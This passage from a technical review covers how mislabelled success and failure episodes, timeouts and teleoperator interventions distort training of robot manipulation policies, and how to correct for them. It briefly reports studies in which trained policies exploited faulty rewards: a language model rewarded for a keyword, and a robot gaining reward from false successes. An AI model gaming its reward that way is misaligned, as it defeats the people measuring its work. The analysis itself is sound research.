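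The value function may be a bigger problem. It learns from all the data for the task. If teleoperators free most stuck sleeves, most episodes with a stuck sleeve end in success, and the value function could learn that a stuck sleeve does little harm. That estimate would be accurate for a robot with a helper standing by, but not for a robot working alone.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the outcome label only to what the policy did after the last intervention. If the policy folds a garment alone for 40 seconds, a teleoperator spends 10 seconds freeing a sleeve, and the policy then finishes the job, the label applies only to the policy's actions after the sleeve was freed.

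| Seconds | In control | How the method uses the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–40 | Policy | No outcome label |
| 40–50 | Teleoperator | The policy copies the movements, but they get no outcome label |
| 50–90 | Policy | Labelled as a success |

If the fold had failed, only the last 40 seconds would count as a failure, so the failure label would not apply to the teleoperator's good work on the sleeve. If the teleoperator had finished the fold, none of the policy's work would get a label.

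The rule is cautious and leaves some information unused. People usually step in because something has gone wrong, so the first 40 seconds probably contain a mistake, but the rule doesn't mark them as bad. It also needs an accurate record of who was in control at each moment.

The method, HABC, makes a second change. RECAP's predicted value mixes the chance of success with the time left. If a failure counts as −1, a value of −0.40 could describe a certain success 80 seconds away, or a success 40 seconds away with a one-in-four chance of failing first. HABC splits the value function into two parts, called *heads*, that share the same underlying model:

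- The *viability* head predicts p, the chance that the policy can still succeed. It learns from successes and failures.
- The *efficiency* head predicts E, minus the number of steps until success. It learns only from successful stretches, including successful corrections, because a failure has no such number.

Each head has its own advantage. With z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and with a prime for the value one step later, they are

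A_v = z′ − z

A_e = −1 + E′ − E

Using z instead of p keeps small improvements visible when success is almost certain. The efficiency advantage is zero if one step of work brings the robot exactly one step closer to finishing. HABC then combines the two into a weight:

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e)

The weight lies between 0 and 2. It depends mostly on viability when success is doubtful and on efficiency when success is likely. Suppose the robot has a 20 percent chance of success, regrasps a sleeve and raises the chance to 40 percent, but gets no closer to finishing by the efficiency head's estimate. Then A_v is 0.98, A_e is −1 and the weight is about 1.53, so the policy copies the regrasp more strongly than usual. If the chance of success stays at 95 percent and the robot wastes a step, the weight is about 0.26.

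These weights apply only to rollout data labelled as successful. Failed rollouts train the viability head but have zero weight in policy training. HABC therefore still filters the policy's training data by outcome, and it discards useful stretches of failed rollouts like those Cai and colleagues recovered.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with a two-armed robot on three tasks: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle inside, and packing three items into a snack bag before pulling its drawstring. They ran 50 trials per policy.

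| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, same practice budget as its rivals | Best HABC policy after further rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fair comparison with other ways of using practice data, and HABC scored highest there on all three tasks. On the snack bag, though, it succeeded 11 times in 50, compared with 6 in 50 for demonstrations alone, and that difference could be chance. The results in the last column come after more practice than the other methods got. They are also from the best of the policies trained in those later rounds, which tends to inflate the result.

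One baseline, "Imit-Recap", uses RECAP's threshold to decide which movements to copy but leaves out the text indicating to the policy whether the advantage was positive, so outperforming it doesn't show that HABC is better than RECAP. HABC's rule for interventions also changed together with its way of weighting movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

The evidence for the efficiency head is clearer. Adding it to a version with only the viability head shortened successful attempts on every task, by 32 to 162 frames on average.

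In the later rounds, HABC also applied its weights to the corrections. The average correction got a weight between 0.95 and 1.1, depending on the task, compared with 0.68 to 0.86 for the policy's own successful movements. This offers some support for RECAP's simpler rule, since most corrections seem worth copying. But individual weights still varied, which suggests that the rule rates the worst corrections too highly.

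### Why a timeout is not a failure

A team that needs a shirt folded within 200 seconds is right to label a slower fold as a failure. But a value function that treats this failure as final becomes too pessimistic, a problem that also arises with the "done" marks in ArmnetBench's files. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) calls this pessimism *truncation bias*.

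RECAP has this problem because it gives the full failure penalty to an episode that runs out of time. Its value function predicts from the robot's observation and the instruction, which don't include the time remaining. Suppose that a nearly finished shirt needs another 10 seconds, or −0.05 on the 200-second scale. Nine times in ten the robot has enough time to finish, and once in ten the episode stops first and gets −1. The average return is then about −0.145, the same as if the shirt always needed 29 seconds to finish. The value function will therefore underrate the scene, even though the robot's last few movements leading to it were fine.

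The bias is worst for policies that recover from their mistakes. A robot that drops a shirt, picks it up and tries again may be close to success when the team stops it.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by looking for scenes in timed-out episodes that resemble scenes from successful ones. Their scale runs from −1, for a finished task, to 1, for a task that the robot will never finish. They calculate each value from the scene that follows:

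V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min(l(s), V(s′))

Here s′ is the next scene, and l(s) is −1 if the task is finished and 1 otherwise. The number γ is slightly below 1, so the value rises a little with each step away from success. A scene k steps before success has the value 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.81 at 10 steps, about zero at 69 steps and 0.73 at 200.

The estimate has two stages. The first uses only successful episodes and applies this formula to assign a value to every scene that leads to success. All other scenes keep the value 1. The second stage repeats the calculation on the whole dataset, but replaces l(s) with the value from the first stage.

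For example, a robot tries to fold a shirt in three episodes. The first succeeds, and 50 steps before the end the shirt lies flat with its sleeves tucked in. The second times out, but at one point the shirt looks the same as it did in the first. The third also times out, and the shirt never reaches any state that appears in a successful episode.

In the first stage, the tucked-in shirt gets a value of −0.21. In the second stage, the matching scene in the second episode gets about −0.20 instead of 1. This improvement spreads to earlier scenes, so the one ten steps before gets about −0.08. Everything in the third episode stays at 1. An episode that times out now keeps a value of 1 throughout only if nothing in it resembled the path to a success.

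No two camera images are identical, so in practice a neural network determines which scenes count as similar. The method's main weakness is that the network will overestimate the chance of success when an attempt that is bound to fail looks like one that is likely to succeed.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with several others, including value learning in the style of RECAP. One of the three tests used 150 demonstrations of a teleoperator trying to fold a towel into a triangle, half successful and half timed out. The operator was not very skilled and often had to try again. The researchers took scenes from the successful episodes and measured how often each method predicted that the robot could finish within the time it actually took. The new method scored more than twice as high as the next best, a version of itself without the second stage. It was slightly worse at recognising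 that timed-out episodes were unlikely to finish soon.

Some of that gain comes from optimism, since a method that always predicted imminent success would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. But the average of the two measures also improved significantly in all three tests. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg. The policy in that task never recovered after dropping the nut, so its timed-out episodes really were failures.

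These tests measured prediction quality, not whether a policy trained on the predictions would fold better. A team can avoid some guesswork by recording why each failed episode ended. A shirt on the floor, out of the robot's reach, is a final failure, but a robot that reaches the time limit with a half-folded shirt may only have needed more time.

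## Estimating how wrong labels change the trained robot

Random labelling errors make good and bad actions look more alike, but they seldom change which one looks better. Let a be the false-success rate, the share of failed episodes that get a success label. Let b be the false-failure rate, the share of successful episodes that get a failure label. Now take all the episodes in which the robot flicks the shirt flat, and suppose they truly succeed with probability p. Their success labels come from correctly labelled successes and wrongly labelled failures:

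apparent success rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are both 5 percent, flicks that succeed 80 percent of the time are labeled successful 77 percent of the time, and tugs that succeed 60 percent of the time are labeled successful 59 percent of the time. The flick still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

The better action stays ahead as long as a + b is below 1. If they add up to 1, the labels carry no information, as when someone presses "success" every time (a = 1, b = 0). If the sum is above 1, the ranking reverses, but that would require a labeler who does worse than chance, for example by mixing up the two buttons.

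Smaller gaps take more data to detect. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)². Compared with perfect labels, this means about 1.2 times as many episodes if a and b are both 5 percent, twice as many if a is 20 percent and b is 10 percent, and 25 times as many if both are 40 percent.

The overall share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they distort the measured success rate. In the earlier dataset of 3,000 episodes, about 4 percent of labels were wrong, but the share of failures labeled as successes (a) was 24 percent and the share of successes labeled as failures (b) was 1.7 percent. That makes 1 − a − b only 0.74, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 7.4 points. A team that knows both rates can calculate the true success rate by subtracting a from the apparent rate and dividing the result by 1 − a − b. In that dataset, an apparent 90 percent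 becomes a true 88.8 percent.

### Why the same errors hurt weak and strong robots differently

The table assumes 5 percent errors each way and varies only how often the robot truly succeeds.

| True success rate | Failures among the labelled successes | Successes among the labelled failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 63% |

The policies in ArmnetBench succeeded cleanly in about 23 percent of rollouts. At that rate, 1,000 rollouts contain 230 successes and 770 failures. If 5 percent of each group is mislabelled, a filter that keeps the episodes labelled as successes will keep about 219 successes and 38 failures, so about 15 percent of the episodes it keeps are failures. A policy trained on these episodes will copy those failures, but its training data is still much better than the raw rollouts, of which 77 percent are failures.

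When 90 percent of episodes truly succeed, wrong labels have almost no effect on filtering, which loses 5 percent of the good episodes and keeps hardly any bad ones. They do more harm to methods that push the policy away from failures, because nearly a third of the episodes these methods treat as failures are good folds. A method that makes every movement in an episode labeled a failure less likely would make those good folds less likely too. AFIL should be affected less, because mixing successes into its failure generator's data makes the two generators' outputs more similar, which weakens the steering.

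A value function averages over many episodes, so random errors mostly pull its predictions closer together. These errors do more harm in rare scenes. If only ten episodes show the robot freeing a sleeve from under the collar, one wrong label moves the estimated success rate for that scene by 10 percentage points.

### When the errors favour one method

All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every action and policy. Suppose one policy tends to leave the back of the shirt bunched up where the camera can't see it. It truly succeeds 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent of its failures look like successes. Its labeled success rate is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84 percent. If another policy succeeds 80 percent of the time and its failures are all obvious, its labeled success rate is 80 percent, so a team that relies on the labels will pick the worse policy.

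Collecting more episodes only makes the team more confident in the wrong choice. If the team uses the worse policy's rollouts that were labeled successes for another round of training, 24 of every 84, or 29 percent, will actually be failures.

The same thing can happen between two movements of a single policy, and training then makes the misleading movement more common. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows this with an automatic judge that labeled many failures as successes. The true success rate rose from about 55 to 70 percent over roughly the first 300 updates, then stalled and eventually fell, while the success rate reported by the judge stayed high. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot in a simulated nut-assembly task collected more and more reward from false successes without ever assembling the nut.

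### From a tired labeler to the next round of data

A tired labeler's errors are probably uneven too. At the end of a shift, they can still see that a shirt is in a heap, but may stop checking whether a sleeve sticks out.

Suppose the robot has two ways to finish a fold. A careful tuck takes 20 seconds and is neat 95 percent of the time, while a quick flip takes 10 seconds and is neat 70 percent of the time. The rest are crooked, which counts as failure under the success criterion. On RECAP's scale for a 200-second task, a neat tuck has a return of −0.10, a neat flip −0.05 and a failure −1. The value function learns to predict the average return.

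| Labeler | Average return of the tuck | Average return of the flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive, fails every crooked fold | −0.145 | −0.335 |
| Tired, passes nine crooked folds in ten | −0.105 | −0.079 |

The tired labeler still marks the tuck as a success more often than the flip, 99.5 percent of the time against 97. But RECAP also rewards speed, and the flip's extra failure labels no longer outweigh the 10 seconds it saves. This gives the flip the higher advantage, so more flips carry the text "Advantage: positive" in training, and the policy flips more often. In this example, the flip gains the higher advantage once labelers overall mark about 79 percent of the crooked folds as successes, so one tired person among several attentive ones would not cause the change.

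If the robot used both methods equally before training and flips 80 percent of the time afterwards, its true success rate falls from 82.5 to 75 percent. If the labeler is just as tired in the next round, the apparent success rate falls only from 98.3 to 97.5 percent, and the average finish time drops by 3 seconds. This looks like progress to the team. The new round also contains more crooked folds than the last one, nearly all labelled as successes.

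An attentive labeler could still restore the right order in the second round. RECAP retrains its value function on all the data collected so far, so with two rounds of equal size, the pooled averages would be about −0.12 for the tuck and −0.24 for the flip.

### Experiments with wrong labels in robot training

Experiments that flip people's success labels and then train a real robot on them are hard to find. The closest is a simulation in *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method similar to RECAP. A value model scores 20-step stretches of the robot's rollouts, and the program marks the best 30 percent in each task as positive and the rest as negative. Zhao and colleagues flipped some of these marks at random, trained a policy on the result and measured its success rate on two sets of simulated tasks.

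| Marks flipped | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| All marks shuffled within each task | 81.7% | 39.6% |

Shuffled marks carry no information, so the gain from correct marks was a little over 5 points. Flipping one mark in ten removed at least half of that gain, though by the formula differences would shrink by only a fifth. This may be partly because positive marks were in the minority, as successes are for a weak robot. If both kinds of mark are flipped at the same rate, flipping 10 percent makes about 21 percent of the resulting positive marks wrong.

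The first drop may also overstate the harm from wrong labels. Marking the best 20 or 40 percent as positive, instead of 30, lowered performance by 2 to 3 points even with no labels flipped, so the unflipped policy seems to benefit from well-tuned settings. The test is also less severe than real labelling in one respect, because a person who mislabels an episode mislabels every stretch of it at once. Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic errors on rare recoveries are a different risk.

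Wrong labels can't do much harm to a policy that hardly uses labels. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess robot learned from demonstrations and its own rollouts, with the outcome label attached to every frame. It succeeded 30 percent of the time when given the positive label, 24 percent with the negative label and 26 percent with no label. It did no better than behaviour cloning.

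*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives error rates alongside results from a real robot. The robot had to search shelves and cabinets for a toy using only the camera on its wrist, after which a general-purpose policy tried to grasp it. Teleoperators recorded the training episodes and labelled an episode as a success if the grasp worked. The reward came from an object detector, which gave a large bonus when the toy appeared in the right part of the picture. The toy was always out of view at the start, so a high reward in the first 30 percent of an episode usually meant the detector was wrong, and Hu and colleagues counted such episodes as mislabelled.

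| Task and training data | Episodes mislabelled | Search score | Toy grasped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookshelf-P | 2.7% | 92.4% | 44.4% |
| Bookshelf-D | 68.8% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| Shelf and cabinet | 23.8% | 78.2% | 40.0% |
| Complex scene, four teleoperators | 12.8% | 54.8% | 20.0% |
| Complex scene, one expert | 6.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

The evidence is weak for Hu and colleagues' conclusion that cleaner data goes with better results. The robot grasped the toy equally often in the cleanest task and in the one with 69 percent errors, and the grasp rates have standard errors of 9 to 17 points. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and only the complex scene allows a comparison within one task. There, the expert succeeded in 94 percent of demonstrations and the group of four in 60 percent, so the expert's skill could explain the whole improvement.

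Bookshelf-D went surprisingly well, even though the detector's errors affected 75 percent of the successful episodes and 57 percent of the failed ones. The errors may have done so little damage because they weren't more common in the failed episodes. A person's errors may also follow a different pattern from a detector's.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* also measures how many false successes a second check can remove. Of the 500 episodes per task that its joint-reading rule had passed, 47.6 percent were really failures when the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, and 31.8 percent were when it inserted a peg. A filter using that rule would have a policy copy almost as many bad cube transfers as good ones. (The rates depend on how far the experiment shifted the objects and changed their friction, so they don't predict error rates elsewhere.)

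A detector using joint speeds caught 97 percent of the false successes for the cube but only 65 percent for the peg. A detector using the object's position in the final image caught 99 percent for the cube and 94 percent for the peg. Applied to all 500 peg episodes, the joint-speed detector would cut the share of failures among the kept episodes from 32 to about 17 percent, and the image detector would cut it to about 3 percent. The joint-speed detector would probably do worse on a real robot, because it relied on speed differences of around one part in a thousand, which sensor noise would hide. The study didn't train a policy on the cleaned labels, so it doesn't show how much the cleaning would improve a policy.

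*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) shows that the effect of wrong labels depends on the amount of feedback. It used three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door. A scripted teacher marked individual actions as good or bad, and the researchers flipped up to 40 percent of the marks at random. On the pole task, an ordinary learner coped with 40 percent errors when feedback was unlimited, but with limited feedback it did much worse and even lost what it had learned. This is consistent with the formula, by which flipping 40 percent of both the good and the bad marks multiplies the data needed by about 25.

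Li and colleagues then added a classifier that predicts each mark. It keeps the marks that fit its predictions and reverses those that fit worst. With this filter, the learner did well on all three tasks when 30 percent of the marks were wrong. At 40 percent, it was unstable on the pole task and fell short of a successful landing on the spacecraft task. The method requires a few dozen correct marks to start from and a known error rate. It also assumes that errors are random, so a classifier trained on marks from a labeler who always passes crooked folds would learn to pass them too.

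### Two language-model studies that seem to disagree

There is more evidence from language models, whose attempts a program can easily generate and score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The result depends on the same factor, 1 − a − b. If it is positive, wrong answers die out, and label errors only slow this down. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In an experiment that trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python and flipped its rewards at random, the model improved when the factor was positive and got worse when it was negative, as predicted.

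Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no harmless level of label error. When they replaced correct answers to mathematics problems in the training data with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong answers and by 9.8 with 100 percent. They also tested real human errors on 600 tasks in which a model writes a database query. Annotators had given wrong answers for 62 percent of the tasks, and models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on corrected ones.

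In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. A random flip affects one attempt, and the other attempts at the same question help correct it, whereas a wrong answer key affects every attempt. Here, the wrong key rewarded the model for mistakes it was already prone to make. The size of the effect also depends on the model and subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most combinations of model and subject performed nearly as well as with clean training when up to 30 percent of the answers were wrong in a similar way.

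False successes do much more harm when a model can learn to produce them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment where any answer containing a chosen keyword earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that with "python" as the keyword, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with correct rewards. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't do similar harm, because using it didn't increase the reward enough.

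There are several reasons to doubt that these results carry over to robots:

- Robot teams have far less data. Slower learning may be acceptable for a program that can generate more answers overnight, but a team that stops after 600 rollouts may never reach the result that the theory promises.
- Robot policies usually train on recorded episodes in a few rounds. This gives them fewer chances to discover a trick and build on it, and people can notice the trick between rounds and change the success criterion.
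- Demonstrations keep many robot policies close to sensible behaviour. In *PAVE*, they kept their positive marks however many rollout marks the researchers flipped.
- The language-model evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the same family, Qwen, and none trained agents on long tasks.

The distinction between a random flip and a wrong answer key seems useful for robots. An occasional slip of the finger resembles the flip, while a bad success criterion or a blocked camera resembles the wrong key, because it mislabels the same kind of episode every time. A team should probably spend more effort on finding these repeated errors, even if slips are more common.

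### Remedies and their costs

**Relabelling doubtful cases.** Rechecking every label doubles the labour, but most errors are among the less common label. If 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures are mislabelled, 1,000 rollouts contain about 50 errors. For the robot that succeeds 23 percent of the time, about 257 rollouts are labelled successes, including 38 of the errors. At a true success rate of 90 percent, 140 are labelled failures, including 45 of the errors.

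A second person could review only the episodes with the less common label, and the team could keep that label only when both people agree. For the weaker robot, this lowers the share of failures among episodes labelled as successes from 15 percent to about 1 percent. For the stronger robot, it lowers the share of successes among those labelled as failures from 32 percent to 2.4 percent. At a minute per video, the review takes about four hours for the weaker robot and a little over two for the stronger one. It also removes about 11 real successes from the weaker robot's data.

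These gains depend on the two people making mistakes independently. Errors that both would make because of a blocked view or a bad criterion take longer to fix. Zhu and Kang had one person propose a correction for each database question and another verify it, and repeated this until the answer passed. Gupta and Joshi found that such rechecking was the only remedy that worked against wrong reference answers.

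If labelers guess on the 10 percent of episodes that are borderline, about 5 percent of all labels will be wrong. Letting them mark these episodes "unsure" could prevent most of those errors. Discarding the unsure episodes would lose a tenth of the data, including the crooked folds that would help train a value function to distinguish success from failure near the boundary. Sending them to a second labeler would keep them in the training data but requires 100 extra reviews per 1,000 episodes.

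Labelers may also ignore the extra button, as the operators in the disassembly project did on their training rollouts. An automatic judge can apply a stricter rule without anyone pressing a button. *VLAW* (2026) counted an episode as a success only if its judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and this threshold greatly reduced false successes.

**Weighting by labeler reliability.** A success label from a lenient person is weaker evidence than one from a strict person. If the robot truly succeeds with probability p, the chance that an episode labelled as a success really is one is

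(1 − b)p / [(1 − b)p + a(1 − p)]

For the robot that succeeds 23 percent of the time, a labeler who mislabels 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures gives success labels that are right 85 percent of the time. If another labeler marks 24 percent of failures as successes and 2 percent of successes as failures, that person's success labels are right only 55 percent of the time. When a training program copies the episodes labeled as successes, it can weight the first labeler's by 0.85 and the second's by 0.55 instead of weighting them equally.

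The main difficulty is measuring a and b for each labeler. With 100 known failures, a team can estimate a false-success rate near 20 percent to within about 8 percentage points. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs about 1,000 episodes to produce that many failures, and the labeler's error rate may change before the team finishes measuring it.

For methods that use rewards, a program can replace a label of 1 or 0 with (label − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the fraction of failures labeled as successes and b is the fraction of successes labeled as failures. On average, this gives true successes a reward of 1 and true failures a reward of 0. If one person labeled everything, the correction only rescales the rewards, so it helps most when strict and lenient labelers have judged different policies. It also magnifies random variation when 1 − a − b is small. Zhu and Kang found that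 such corrections did not make up for wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes.

Weights can also come from the recordings. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to recorded movements with atypical consequences. With this weighting, added label noise lowered performance by 1.6 points instead of 3.5 on one simulated benchmark, and by 3.0 instead of 5.6 on another. The method also reduced the harm from noisy actions and from shortened episodes, and it needs no measurements of the labelers. But a rare, clever recovery may also look atypical, so a team should check that it isn't discarding the behaviour it most wants to keep.

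## Finding what a successful episode hides, and recording it

A correct success label can omit much of what happened. Suppose one robot folds the shirt in a single pass, while another drops it twice, pushes a cup to the edge of the table and finishes ten seconds before the time limit. Both episodes are successes under the sample criterion, and relabelling them won't capture the difference because both labels are already correct.

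*RoboGrade* measures how common these differences are. It uses one rubric to annotate 2,301 real-robot episodes from 23 sources, covering 15 kinds of robot. The rubric covers completion, the share of steps achieved, harmful events (such as drops, collisions and spills), and repeated attempts at a step. For failures, it also covers whether the robot could still have finished without help. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the first annotations, and people reviewed half of the episodes.

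The robots completed the task in 58 percent of episodes, and 38.9 percent of those successes contained harm, a retry or both. In 61.2 percent of the failures, the robot completed at least one step, and 90.7 percent of the failures ended in a state from which it could have continued. The rates would probably be different in a typical folding project, since several of the sources exist to collect failures and anomalies.

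The sources also define success differently. In RoboArena, an evaluator could count lifting an object as a success even if the robot then dropped it, whereas *RoboGrade* requires the goal to hold at the end. REBOOT's labels group attempts that went wrong and then recovered with failures, but *RoboGrade* counts those attempts as complete if the robot reached the goal. A team that pools labels from several datasets without checking how each defines success will mix these rules.

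### Turning the details into a score

*RoboGrade* combines its annotations into a score from 0 to 5:

score = base − harm − retries − dead end

- The base is 5 for a completed task. Otherwise it is 4 times the share of steps achieved.
- The harm penalty is 0.5 if the worst event was minor and 2 if it was severe.
- The retry penalty is 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for three or more.
- The dead-end penalty is 1 if the robot failed and could not have finished from where it stopped.

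An episode with any progress scores at least 1. In one example, a robot has to place three rings. It drops the third on the table, picks it up again and places it, so the episode scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.

The weights are a value judgement. A robot that finishes the job but breaks something scores 3, the same as one that harmlessly completes three of four steps. The team adjusted the weights until the scores looked right to people, then had two other people compare 200 pairs of episodes. The score matched their preferences 80 percent of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 88 percent.

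People don't always care about what the score penalises. Someone who just wants a shirt folded may not mind that the robot fumbled. When RoboArena's evaluators judged two successes equally good, the scores were equal only 35 percent of the time, mostly because the score penalises retries and minor harm. With a score based on progress alone, they were equal 83 percent of the time.

The team also tested whether the score helps choose training data. In simulation, they collected 1,926 rollouts of a robot trying to put an object in a basket, and disturbed the robot along the way, for example by opening its gripper too early. About 79 percent of the rollouts succeeded. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on either ordinary successes or the highest-scoring episodes, with the same number of video frames in each set, and tested each policy in 200 new scenes.

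| Training frames | Harm, successes only | Harm, top-scored | Success, successes only | Success, top-scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | 40.1% | 31.9% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| 24,000 | 37.2% | 31.6% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| 47,000 | 32.5% | 30.4% | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Every top-scored episode was also a success, so the outcome label could not have separated the two training sets. They differed because 57 to 58 percent of the ordinary successes contained harm or retries.

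The benefit mostly disappeared with more data. At 47,000 frames, even a random selection that included failures led to harm in 30.7 percent of tests, practically the same as with the top-scored set. Real-robot teams usually have little data, so the small training sets are probably the relevant ones for them. But the simulator scored these episodes from exact forces and positions, and a person scoring from video would make more mistakes. Harm also stayed at about 30 percent however the team chose the data.

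### Detours that a policy copies

Like most success criteria, *RoboGrade* doesn't penalise a robot for taking a roundabout route. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, AgiBot tested how such routes affect a policy. The robot had to pick up and place a block with its right arm, then do the same with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent contained pauses and detours. The wrist's path was on average 33 percent longer in the demonstrations with pauses and detours than in the clean ones.

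Raising detours from zero to 80 percent lengthened the average path by 21.5 centimetres in the demonstrations and 19.4 centimetres in the policies' own rollouts, so the policies kept about 90 percent of the extra distance. They kept only 45 percent of the extra *jerk*, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, so they smoothed the motion but still took longer paths. The job took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3.

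This result comes from one task and one type of policy, so the 90 percent figure may not hold exactly for others. The direction of the effect is what one would expect from behaviour cloning.

AgiBot recommends accepting demonstrations based on success and on path length, smoothness and duration, which a program can compute from the recorded joint positions without a labeler. In AgiBot's experiment with the hidden block, however, leaning over to look for the block made the demonstrations longer but also taught the robot to choose the correct arm. A strict limit on path length might have excluded those demonstrations.

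Automatic checks take less effort, but they detect different faults. Ye and colleagues ran four on about 10,208 hours of robot data to find sudden jumps, extreme values and disagreements between the recorded commands and positions. The checks and some basic validity tests flagged 135 hours, or 1.3 percent. They detect broken recordings but would not flag a smooth detour.

### Damage on the way to the goal

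Harm matters more than a detour, and a policy can have a high success rate while causing a lot of it. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built an add-on for robot simulators that gives every tracked object, and the robot itself, a health value. It starts at 100 and falls when force, heat or liquid exceeds what the object can take. For forces, the loss at each step is

damage = sensitivity × max(load − threshold, 0)

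A fragile object gets a low threshold and a high sensitivity. The team then ran GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on eight household tasks without extra training. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
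| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

Averaged over all eight tasks, GR00T completed 60 percent of attempts but only 11 percent without damage. The 11 percent figure is strict because any measured damage counts, and it depends on thresholds that people set by hand. But average health while GR00T opened the microwave door was about 34 out of 100, so the damage came from more than light contact. An outcome label for that task would record only that the door was open.

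### When the instruction restricts the method

Sometimes the person giving an instruction cares how the robot does the task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests instructions such as putting a carrot on a plate while holding it by the green end. Checking only the plate can't show whether the robot held the carrot as instructed.

*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures *task success*, which means that the robot reached the required end state, and *joint success*, which means that it also met every condition in the instruction. Each of its eight simulated tasks has 6 to 12 versions of the instruction, all starting from exactly the same scene. The versions differ in details such as which arm to use, which way to go round a divider or which button to press first.

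After training on the benchmark's demonstrations, the policy π0.5 had an average task success of 79.3 percent and a joint success of 52.4 percent. The gap varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Task success | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort blocks in order | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Press buttons in order | 92.6% | 62.0% |
| Carry an object past a divider | 100% | 45.6% |
| Shake a bottle | 99.0% | 1.9% |

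In the bottle task, the robot reached the end state in 103 of 104 tests but shook the bottle as instructed in only two tests. Anyone labelling only the end state would have rated this policy almost perfect.

Guo and colleagues kept only the demonstrations that met every condition. The policy trained on them learned to sort blocks in the right order but not to shake a bottle in the right way, so bad demonstrations can't explain that failure.

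### Successful demonstrations that use unreliable methods

A demonstration can be clean, quick and harmless and still be a bad one to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. A person can do this reliably, but the spoon tends to slip when a robot imitates the grasp. These demonstrations all count as successes, and even an expert watching the videos might not notice the problem.

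Demo-SCORE uses the robot's own attempts to choose which demonstrations to keep. Researchers train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it and label each rollout as a success or a failure. A small classifier then learns which arm positions tend to occur in successful rollouts. The researchers apply the classifier to every moment of each demonstration, average the results and discard the demonstrations that look most like failed rollouts.

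On four real tasks, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points, using 100 to 125 labelled rollouts per task. It discarded demonstrations in which the robot approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the first policy never succeeded, so the team used the share of five subtasks completed in place of success labels. The new policy completed the whole task 20 percent of the time.

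Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trace each rollout's outcome back to the demonstrations that shaped it. In simplified form, they compute

influence of a demonstration = average over rollouts of R × S

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and S estimates how much training on the demonstration made the robot's actions in that rollout more likely. Demonstrations that mostly encouraged failures get a negative score.

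In one test of CUPID, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. With demonstrations chosen by CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials. Demo-SCORE couldn't have been used because it needs some successful rollouts. A method that selects for consistent-looking movements kept the sliding demonstrations, because the others varied more.

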